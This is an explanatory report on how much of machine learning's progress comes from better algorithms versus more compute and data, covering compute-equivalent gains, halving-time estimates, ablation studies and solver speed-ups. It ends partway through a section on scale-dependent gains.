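# How much of machine learning's progress comes from better algorithms, and how quickly old benchmarks become easy

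## What algorithmic progress means and how it is counted

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in the methods for building a system, apart from growth in hardware or data. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older method's result. Forecasters care about this number because computing power is expensive, while a better method, once published, costs the next user very little. Published rates range from under 2-fold to about 60-fold a year, partly because people count different things as algorithmic progress.

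### Compute, data and methods

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early OpenAI study of algorithmic progress, identifies algorithmic innovation, data, and the compute available for training as the three inputs that drive progress in AI.

Compute is the easiest of them to count. A modern system is a neural network, essentially a long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters over many examples to improve the output, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. This arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. For a language model, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in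 the training text. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, almost a million times as much, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Data means the text, images or other examples used for training, and both their quantity and quality matter. Methods are everything else in the design: the architecture (how the network is laid out), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and the training recipe, including whether to use the available computation for a larger model or for more text. The best-known improvement in methods is the transformer, an architecture from 2017 that underlies nearly all current language models.

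Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers shape how the model uses what it has learned, for instance by training it further on good answers to questions.

Researchers also commonly score the result in two ways, by prediction error and by benchmark. Loss is the average error in predicting the next token, where the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 20, its loss is about 3.0 and its perplexity is 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, usually scored out of 100. Benchmarks are closer to what people want from a system,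 but they have a maximum score that a model can reach.

Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and a formula that describes the fall is called a scaling law. The one in widest use comes from a DeepMind team in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The fitted scaling law lets them estimate how a method would perform at a scale where nobody has tested it.

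### A capability curve that shifts left

On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, in powers of ten, and capability on the vertical axis, each method forms a rising curve. A better method reaches each level of capability with less compute, so its curve lies further to the left. The size of this shift is the compute-equivalent gain.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned this picture into a procedure. It compares the scores of two models, each trained as efficiently as possible with compute C, one without the improvement and one with it. It then estimates how much compute, C′, the unimproved method would need to match the improved model's score. The gain is C′/C. They applied this to techniques that developers add after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a calculator or a search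 engine, and found that most improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A gain of 5 on arithmetic questions does not make a model five times better trained in general, though, because a calculator helps with arithmetic while extra pretraining tends to help on all tasks.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some score and a new method needs 25, the gain is 4. If training compute also grows tenfold over the same years, effective compute grows 40-fold, because the old method would need 40 times the original compute to match the new result.

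Suppose a new method multiplies effective compute by 4 and a bigger compute budget multiplies it by 10, so that it rises from 100 units to 4,000. If we divide the gain by subtraction, the method's share depends on which change we count first. If the method comes first, it raises effective compute from 100 to 400, which is 300 of the 3,900 units gained, or 8%. If the budget comes first, the method raises effective compute from 1,000 to 4,000, which is 77% of the gain. Logarithms remove the dependence on order because they turn multiplication into addition. The method's share is then log 4 / log 40, about 38%, and the budget's share is log 10 / log 40, about 62%.

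A method's share depends on how much the budget grew as well as on how good the method is. If the budget had grown a hundredfold instead of tenfold, the method's share would have dropped to 23%, even though the method would have been just as good. A falling share for algorithms may therefore only mean that spending on chips has grown.

Hernandez and Brown made this kind of estimate for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. Compute had grown by a factor of 300,000, and algorithmic efficiency, measured on image classification, had grown by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gives 7.5 million. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about 20% of that total growth. They rightly called this part of their work speculative. It estimates how much compute it would have taken to scale the models of 2012 up to the abilities of 2018 with more parameters, more data and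 some tuning but no new ideas, and nobody ever ran that experiment.

Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that the gain is the same at every compute budget, but some improvements are scale-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical case of a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP. For such a method, a gain reported without a budget is close to meaningless.

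The estimated halving time also depends on which score is chosen as the target. The 2024 essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* reproduces a result from image classification in which this choice changes the estimate by as much as a factor of ten.

### From halving times to yearly factors

Some authors report a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed result falls by half. Others report the factor by which that compute falls each year. A halving time of T months equals a yearly factor of 2^(12/T), so a halving time of eight months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

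| Halving time | Factor in one year | Factor in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 16 months | 1.7 | 13 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 181 |
| 6 months | 4 | 1,024 |
| 3 months | 16 | about 1 million |
| 2 months | 64 | about 1 billion |

The eight-month row matches the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper's 95% confidence interval is roughly 5 to 14 months, or between 5.3 and 1.8 times a year. People often round the central estimate to 3 times a year. The rounding makes little difference over one year, but over ten it turns a factor of about 33,000 into one of about 59,000. The bottom rows are a reason to be wary of extrapolating any short, fast trend far into the future.

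### Operations, hardware and price

A training run can get cheaper without any algorithmic progress. Take a run of 10²¹ FLOP on chips that can do at most 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and rent for $2 an hour each. Chips never run at their peak, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The fraction of the peak they achieve is called utilization. At 40% utilization, the run takes 694 chip-hours and costs about $1,390.

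Three changes, each made alone, would lower the bill. A method that needs half the operations brings it to about $695, and so does a chip that is twice as fast for the same rent. Better engineering that raises utilization to 60% brings it to about $926. Only the new method reduces the number of operations, so only its saving is algorithmic progress in the strict sense.

The dollar cost of training can therefore fall much faster than the FLOP count. Hernandez and Brown cite a public contest, DawnBench, in which the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. They estimate that the number of operations needed for the same accuracy fell by a factor of about 10. The two figures cover different periods, so dividing one by the other would not isolate the effect of hardware, cloud prices and utilization, but the gap shows why they preferred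 to count operations.

Mixing the categories can also lead to double counting. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a company that trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. The larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so utilization drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. Someone inside the company could fairly call that a 1.5-fold improvement. But an outsider who assumes that all the new chips run at 60% has already included that improvement, and multiplying by 1.5 would count it twice. Byrnes suspects that similar double counting contributed to a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that algorithmic progress is about fourfold a year. Amodei's description of such gains included running a model more efficiently on its hardware. The idea that double counting explains much of his figure is Byrnes's conjecture,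 and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model.

Data causes a similar but more consequential confusion. If a developer removes junk text from the training data and the next model reaches the old score with half the compute, the curve shifts left just as it would for a better architecture. *AI software progress*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques under one heading. It notes that people often call the total algorithmic progress, though software progress is the better name. Most of the published estimates measure software progress, regardless of their titles. This includes the eight-month figure, since Ho and colleagues state that their model cannot distinguish better data from better use of data.

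### Catching up and moving the frontier

The phrase "less compute for the same result" is ambiguous in another way, which Scher (2025) explains most clearly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. Frontier progress is the gain that new methods bring to the most capable models of the day.

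Catch-up progress is fairly simple to measure from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires estimating how far the old methods would have got with today's compute budgets. Researchers usually do this by training a family of small models with the old method, fitting a scaling law and extrapolating.

The two rates can differ a good deal. Followers know that a capability is achievable, and often roughly how to achieve it. They can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. This can dramatically cut the compute needed for a known capability, though the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation helps the developer of the best model much less, since there is no better model to learn from. Scher's own estimates for 2023 to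 2025, which range from 16 to 60 times a year depending on how he averages, are for catch-up and include post-training. They do not imply that the leading laboratories' methods improve that fast.

Catch-up figures can also understate progress, because they measure only the gains made after someone has first reached a capability. Hernandez and Brown took as their target the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. Their measurement therefore leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up earlier systems, and they thought new capabilities of this kind might be worth a factor of 100 or more. Catch-up figures also understate progress when a method's gain grows with scale. If a new method has a gain of 3 at the old budget and 30 at today's, a catch-up figure records only the factor of 3, even though matching the new result with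 the old method would take 30 times the compute.

### Three ways for an old result to become trivial

People call an old result trivial once its benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models have reached its ceiling and their scores no longer tell them apart. By Hernandez and Brown's count, reaching human-level performance took 15 years on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and seven on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The language benchmark GLUE lasted nine months.

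People also speak of algorithmic progress when a model matches a score that once took much more compute. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train, on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics.

People also use the term "algorithmic progress" when an individual can retrain an old system for very little money. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, according to an estimate by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that Byrnes cites. Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after about three hours of training, which costs $73.

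Saturating a benchmark, matching an older model with a cheaper or smaller one, and retraining an old model for less money are different kinds of progress, and none implies the others. A benchmark can be saturated by models that only a handful of companies could afford to train, and a copy of GPT-2 trained for $73 is no more capable than the original. Saturation is measured by the scores of the best models, cheaper matching by prices and model sizes, and retraining by its total cost, which depends on data, hardware and utilization as well as methods.

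### Three positions

On one view, much of machine learning's progress has come from steady improvements in algorithms, which keep reducing the compute needed for a given result.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, argues that much of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from a few changes that help only as compute budgets rise. On this view, growing compute explains most of the gains.

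The third view, which the researcher Beren Millidge has argued most directly, is that most of what is called algorithmic progress is really better training data.

The camps overlap. Anson Ho, the first author of the eight-month estimate, wrote in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that better data and scale-dependence both play an important role in such measurements, but that he was not sure the numbers added up under either explanation.

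## The case that better algorithms have been a large and steady driver

Researchers who hold this view point out that the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen steeply, faster than chips have improved. They add that programs for older computing problems have sped up in much the same way for decades, so neural networks seem to fit a familiar pattern. The machine-learning measurements cover 2012 to 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues, among others, have since disputed what they measure.

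### AlexNet's accuracy with less compute

Hernandez and Brown set the target at AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, which meant having the right label among five guesses for 79.1% of the test pictures. They took about 15 later networks, mostly in open-source versions that they trained themselves, and counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy. The count is the number of operations per picture, times the number of pictures, times the number of passes through the whole collection. Every network learned from the same pictures, so only two of those numbers differ. These are the networks that set a new record for efficiency:

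| Network | Passes through the pictures | Billions of operations per picture | Saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

AlexNet needed 90 × 0.77, or about 69, billion operations for each picture in the collection. EfficientNet needed 4 × 0.39, or about 1.6, billion, which is 44 times fewer. The number of operations needed therefore halved about every 16 months over seven years. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would give an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

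The networks saved computation in different ways. GoogLeNet did more work per picture than AlexNet but needed less than a tenth as many passes through the training data, while ShuffleNet used very little computation per pass. Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas: sparser connections, batch normalization (rescaling the signals inside a network as it trains), residual connections (shortcuts that let a signal skip layers), automated search for good designs, and matching the network's size to the target accuracy. Shrinking one network to match AlexNet's accuracy cut computation by a factor of 2.1, and the network found by automated search was 1.8 times as efficient as its predecessor. These ideas are not specific to pictures, but Hernandez and Brown left open whether they would help as much on other tasks, such as reasoning.

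The factor of 44 is less certain than it looks. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule (the rule for how much each training step changes the parameters) for the later networks but not for AlexNet. This often improved the measured efficiency two- to fourfold, which accounts for one or two of the about five and a half halvings in a factor of 44. On the other hand, the designers of the later networks were aiming for higher accuracies than AlexNet's, so tuning those networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy could only have raised the factor.

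### Translation, Go and Atari games

For translation, Hernandez and Brown used published training figures. A 2014 English-to-French system took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The smaller version of the original transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2017, and it matched the older system about 20% of the way through training. The compute needed to reach the same performance therefore fell by a factor of 4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸), or about 61, in three years, which means it halved every six months.

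The calculation for the board game Go is similar. DeepMind's AlphaZero took 4.4 times less compute to train than AlphaGo Zero had taken about a year earlier, and it matched the older program after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. It therefore reached the same level with about 8 times less compute (4.4 × 700,000/390,000).

Both cases suggest that image classification was not an exception, but they provide little evidence of a steady trend because each compares only two points. The translation comparison also ends at the transformer, so a high rate is unsurprising. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go result reflects one research group's work over a short time.

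Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, often takes an enormous amount of practice. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) used published training curves from a longer run of results to find how many frames of a game each system had to play before it reached a fixed score. On Atari video games, the number of frames needed to match the median score over 57 games of DQN, a well-known system from 2015, halved about every 11 months. With other systems' scores as the target, the halving time ranged from 10 to 18 months. On simulated control tasks, such as making a stick figure walk, it ranged from 5 to 24 months when the system received the exact positions of the body, and from 4 to 9 months when it had only images.

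Needing fewer frames does not always mean using less compute, though. When researchers retuned an Atari system called Rainbow to learn from little practice, the number of frames it needed fell more than tenfold, mainly because they updated the network more often for each frame. One such version used 32 times as much computation per frame, so it may not have reduced total compute. Meanwhile, the amount of play per game rose 450-fold, from 38.6 days for DQN to 47.6 years for the most ambitious later projects. Dorner attributes roughly half of the progress in top Atari scores to this extra practice, and the rest to a mix of better algorithms and more compute.

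Dorner also shows that such a trend can extrapolate badly. If the fitted curve for one walking task held, a system would learn to walk from a single frame within six and a half years, so the trend must slow before then.

### A trend fitted to published image classifiers

Halving times tend to be shorter for harder targets. An early method can usually reach an easy target with some extra compute, so a new method's saving is modest. The early method might need a practically unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard target, which makes the saving look enormous. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated a halving time of 7.7 months for an ImageNet network whose first guess is right 60% of the time, which is close to AlexNet's level. The estimate fell to 5.4 months at 84% and to 0.67 months, or 20 days, at 88%, about the best anyone had managed.

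One study fitted a single formula to published results from more than a hundred ImageNet models, using each model's accuracy, publication year, training compute and number of training images. In the formula, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, both of which can grow with the calendar year as well as with the actual amounts. Being published a year later raised a model's effective compute by 0.159 on the study's scale, and multiplying its actual compute by 2.7 raised it by 0.154. So a year of new methods was worth slightly more than 2.7 times the compute.

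Refitting the formula to resampled versions of the data gave an average halving time of about nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 25 months. At the upper end, progress would be no faster than Moore's law. Erdil and Besiroglu found no clear sign that new methods also made better use of a given number of pictures.

Erdil and Besiroglu then divided the gains in accuracy between methods, compute and data using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could be counted. Methods got between 25% and 70% of the credit, depending on the two models compared, and compute mostly got between 30% and 50%. From AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a network from the mid-2010s, methods contributed 71% of the improvement. From ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a much larger network trained on far more images, methods contributed 25%, compute 50% and data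 25%. They concluded that methods had mattered about as much as compute overall, with methods ahead in the early years and compute ahead later.

### 231 language models

Ho and colleagues applied this approach to language models. They collected over 400 models from about 200 papers and ran 25 more evaluations themselves. The analysis required each model's publication date, parameter count, amount of training text, and perplexity on one of three standard text collections (the Penn Treebank and two drawn from Wikipedia). The researchers had all of this for 231 models. In the main analysis, they used at most three models from any one paper so that a few papers would not dominate the result.

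Their starting point is DeepMind's scaling law, L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. On its own this formula has no place for progress, since two models of equal size with equal data get the same loss whether they date from 2013 or 2023. Ho and colleagues therefore let N and D count for more as the years go by:

L = E + A/(N × e^(pt))ᵅ + B/(D × e^(qt))ᵝ

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the yearly growth rates due to progress. N × e^(pt) is the effective model size, and D × e^(qt) is the effective data. If q is 0.9, a model published one year later behaves as if it had about 2.5 times (e^0.9) as much text to learn from.

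Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate p + q, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(p + q) years. The paper's central estimates work out at about 0.06 for p and 0.90 for q, which gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or a little under nine months. After refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data, Ho and colleagues report a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the median rate, the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

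Nearly all of the measured progress is in q, the data term. That progress is hard to credit to better algorithms, because q combines better text with better use of text. The split between p and q is also unreliable, since neither is individually distinguishable from zero. Across resampled datasets, higher estimates of one come with lower estimates of the other, so only their sum is reasonably well determined.

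The formula above is one of about 90 variants that Ho and colleagues tried. Some let progress act only on N or only on D, some gave each text collection its own constants, and some let the exponents α and β change over time. They chose between the variants by cross-validation, in which they left out one model at a time, fitted each variant to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the omitted model's loss. The variant they chose drops E, which they could not estimate well, and gives each text collection its own A and B. Another variant had a slightly lower error (0.0485 against 0.0486), but it needed two more parameters and gave a separate rate of progress for each collection.

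Pooling the ten best variants gives a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The choice of formula therefore hardly changes the central estimate, but it does affect the uncertainty. Variants in which the exponents change over time, so that a new method can help large models more than small ones, predicted almost as well as the one Ho and colleagues chose, so their data could not really rule out that kind of progress.

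They also checked this more crudely, without a formula, by looking at how much compute later models had used to match the loss of three well-known ones. The compute needed halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2, every 6.9 months for DeepMind's Gopher, and every 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The rate depends on the target, as Erdil and Besiroglu also found with images, although here the rates differ by a factor of only 2.5.

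The evidence that algorithmic progress has been steady is weaker than the evidence that it has been large. Both fitted formulas assume a constant yearly rate, and Erdil and Besiroglu say they chose one because their data were too thin for anything else. Ho and colleagues tested for a single change of pace by allowing different rates before and after a cutoff year. Progress was clearly faster after the cutoff when it was set at the start of 2017, but the difference was usually slight with later cutoffs. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but said their test could easily miss a smaller one.

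A modified version of the same formula gives an estimate that the transformer was equivalent to about a 7-fold increase in compute at the scale of today's largest models, with an interval from 3 to 46. That is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. On this estimate, most of the total came from other improvements, which is consistent with many contributions adding up.

### Compute contributed more, even on these numbers

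Ho and colleagues' Shapley analysis attributes 60% to 95% of the gains to larger models and more training text, and 5% to 40% to better methods. The share from better methods also shrank. Methods account for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, both of older designs, but 19% from the same 2012 network to GPT-3. They account for only 5% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2, which came a year later.

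Tamay Besiroglu, who co-led the work, said in an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that algorithms had probably improved at a roughly constant rate while compute had grown much faster. He therefore does not take algorithms' shrinking share of progress as a sign that methods are improving more slowly. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher outside the project, said in the same article that compute will account for most of the progress as long as budgets grow at least fourfold a year, but algorithms could account for most of it if spending slows.

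On this reading, then, algorithms can be a large and steady driver without being the largest one.

### Where the factor of 22,000 comes from

People often quote this paper as finding that algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 was equivalent to having 22,000 times as much compute. That number does not match the paper's rate, since a halving time of 8.4 months over eleven years gives a factor of about 54,000. Gundlach and colleagues pair the 22,000 with a factor of 2.83 a year over the same period, which would give about 93,000.

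Ho and colleagues give the figure for 2014 to 2023, starting in 2014 because the earliest model in their data with known training compute dates from that year. They also seem to have used a different rate, since the caption of their effective compute chart refers to the pooled estimate of 7.8 months from the ten best variants.

| Halving time | Period | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 months | 11 years (2012–2023) | about 54,000 |
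| 8.4 months | 9 years (2014–2023) | about 7,400 |
| 7.8 months | 9 years | about 15,000 |
| 7.8 months | 9.4 years | about 22,500 |

A halving time of 7.8 months gives a 22,000-fold reduction over a little more than nine years, for example from early 2014 to mid-2023. Those exact dates are a reconstruction, but the shorter period and the pooled rate come from the paper.

The estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over nine years is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the preferred formula includes doubling times from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which would imply gains from about 17 million-fold down to about 190-fold. Ho and colleagues call their own extrapolation naive and note that their data do not show a gain of even 10,000-fold. They do not claim that anyone could now use modern methods to train a tiny model that matches a huge one.

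The paper also estimates that the compute used in large training runs grew about a millionfold over the same years. Multiplying that by the 22,000-fold gain from better methods gives a roughly 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for about 42% of that increase and compute for about 58%.

### Solvers for older problems

Training a neural network is an optimization problem, a search for the parameters that give the lowest loss. Hernandez and Brown suggested that optimization algorithms in general might follow something like a Moore's law. If so, the rates of algorithmic progress in machine learning are less surprising, and there is some reason to expect them to last.

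Linear programming is one of the oldest examples. It means finding the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost, subject to constraints that are all simple sums. In mixed-integer programming, some of the answers must also be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. Companies sell software called solvers for both kinds of problem. Researchers can run an old and a new solver on the same computer, which separates the effects of software and hardware more cleanly than any of the evidence earlier in this report.

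Hernandez and Brown plotted results that Robert Bixby, the head of the solver company Gurobi, had gathered on 1,892 mixed-integer problems from universities and industry. With the hardware held fixed, the solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a very steady trend. Hernandez and Brown note that Bixby had a commercial reason to show fast progress, and that they knew of no related field with a higher rate. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on such solvers, cites a similar software speed-up, 780,000-fold between 1991 and 2015. It puts the gain from hardware at about 570,000-fold between 1993 and 2015.

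The most careful comparison gives much smaller numbers. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared the best solvers from around 2001 with the best from 2020, choosing the fastest solver of each period for every problem. Software had become about 9 times faster on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones. The 50-fold gain is a doubling only every three and a half years. They also ran the same old code on an old and a new computer, and found that the hardware had become about 20 times faster.

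Part of the gap comes from the choice of problems. Koch and colleagues could compute a speed-up only for problems that the old solvers finished. In one standard benchmark, no old solver could solve 149 of the problems within 24 hours, and new solvers can now solve many of them in seconds. Anyone could get any speed-up they liked by including more such problems and allowing more time, so Koch and colleagues reported these problems separately and said that their average speed-ups considerably underestimate the progress. They say that a hard problem typically first becomes solvable because of a better algorithm. Better algorithms and hardware then both make it faster to solve, until it is easy and only hardware still helps.

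Linear programming also shows that algorithmic progress is not always steady. According to Koch and colleagues, algorithms brought a ninefold gain in the two decades after 2001, compared with the thousandfold gain that Bixby and his co-authors had found for the period up to 2001. In its 2017 slides, Gurobi describes a production-planning problem that could be solved 43,500 times faster by 2003, but reports "little progress since 2004" in algorithms for linear programs. Mixed-integer solvers kept improving while progress in linear programming largely stopped, even though the two fields share many researchers and customers.

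SAT solvers determine whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. To compare the effects of better algorithms and faster hardware, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three old and three new solvers on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the number each one solved.

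| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers (1996, 2001, 2003) | 73, 48, 37 | 76, 71, 93 |
| New solvers (2016, 2019, 2019) | 106, 98, 77 | 188, 190, 195 |

Old software on the old computer solved 53 formulas on average. New software on the old computer solved 94, and old software on the new computer solved 80. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. With twenty years of better hardware, the 1996 solver solved only three more formulas. New software alone adds 41 formulas to the average and new hardware alone adds 27, but the two together add 138. About half of that total gain appears only when both are present, so any division of it between software and hardware is somewhat arbitrary.

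The result comes from a single set of formulas, which Fichte and colleagues had to choose so that the old machine could handle it. Results differ in other fields. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study of computer chess in which hardware mattered about twice as much as software. They also cite Sherry and Thompson's survey of algorithms from textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. Around half of the problems in the survey had seen little or no algorithmic improvement, while those that did improve typically did so at least as fast as Moore's law. People have worked hard on linear programming, SAT and image recognition and made visible progress, so an average over such problems will overstate how fast algorithms improve in general. It may still be a fair guide to language models, which people are now working very hard to improve.

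### A laboratory head's estimate

Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithms become about four times as efficient each year is the best-known recent statement of this view from inside a leading company, though Byrnes suspects it involves double counting. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result halves every six months, compared with every 8.4 months in Ho and colleagues' data and every 16 months for matching AlexNet's accuracy. Amodei's guess deserves some weight because he can see unpublished methods that academic datasets miss, but he also has a commercial interest in how fast the field appears to move, and outsiders cannot check his number. His figure should be higher than Ho and colleagues' even if everyone agreed on the facts, because he counted efficiency gains in running models on hardware as well as savings in operations. It still falls within their interval for the halving time,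 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is equivalent to gains of about 6.3 to 1.8 times a year.

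## The case that growing compute explains most of the gains

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made an older version of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concluded that general methods that can use more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He argued that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but most researchers have worked as if their supply were fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge of the problem as about the only way to improve a program. A few years later much more computation is available, and a simpler method that can use it performs better. In chess, for example, the system that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of the many researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of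 the game.

Sutton argued that the methods that last, including search, are those that can turn extra compute into better results. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, quantified a related claim about language models. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that people quote from Ho and colleagues, one innovation at a time.

### Replacing one part at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one part of a system, or swap it for an older part, to see how much the original part contributes. Gundlach and colleagues did this on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each swap, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

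| Newer part | Older part | Gain from the newer part |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
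| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these changes cuts the compute needed by as much as half, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built an old-fashioned transformer by reverting the activation function, normalization, encoding of word order and learning-rate schedule all at once. The modern version was 1.33 times as efficient as this one, well short of the 3.55 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

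They found the same pattern with the older long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard network for language before the transformer. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. If the separate gains simply multiplied, a modern transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured factor was 7.9.

They explain the shortfall with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Testing old parts one at a time in a modern car would therefore overstate the benefit of each modern replacement. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though. Curves fitted to many training runs give 1.33, but comparing individual runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

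Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other people's work: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts (a design that splits a network into many parts and uses only a few for each token), up to 3 for better training data, and about 1.6 for tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens). Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76. The target is 22,000, so a factor of about 290 is still unaccounted for.

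### Curves with different slopes

They looked for the missing factor by repeating the comparison at different budgets. They trained modern transformers, old-fashioned transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. All of them learned from the same collection of web text, and each family got its own tuning of the learning rate. For each family, they took the lowest loss reached at each budget C and fitted a curve to those points:

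L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α shows how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows.

| Family | a | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Old-fashioned transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

On a graph with logarithmic axes, each of these curves is a straight line with slope −α. If two lines have the same slope, the horizontal distance between them is constant, so the better method has the same compute-equivalent gain at every budget. If the slopes differ, the gain depends on the budget.

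The algebra is short. Suppose a new method with budget C brings the removable loss down to b × C^(−β), and the old method needs a budget C′ to match it. Then

a × C′^(−α) = b × C^(−β)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the gain:

C′/C = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

The gain grows with the compute budget C when β is larger than α, but does not depend on C when the two are equal, because the last exponent is then zero. For the old-fashioned transformer and the LSTM, β/α − 1 is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by 10^0.33, or roughly 2.1. The published constants give the following figures, which are approximate because the exponents are rounded.

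| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |

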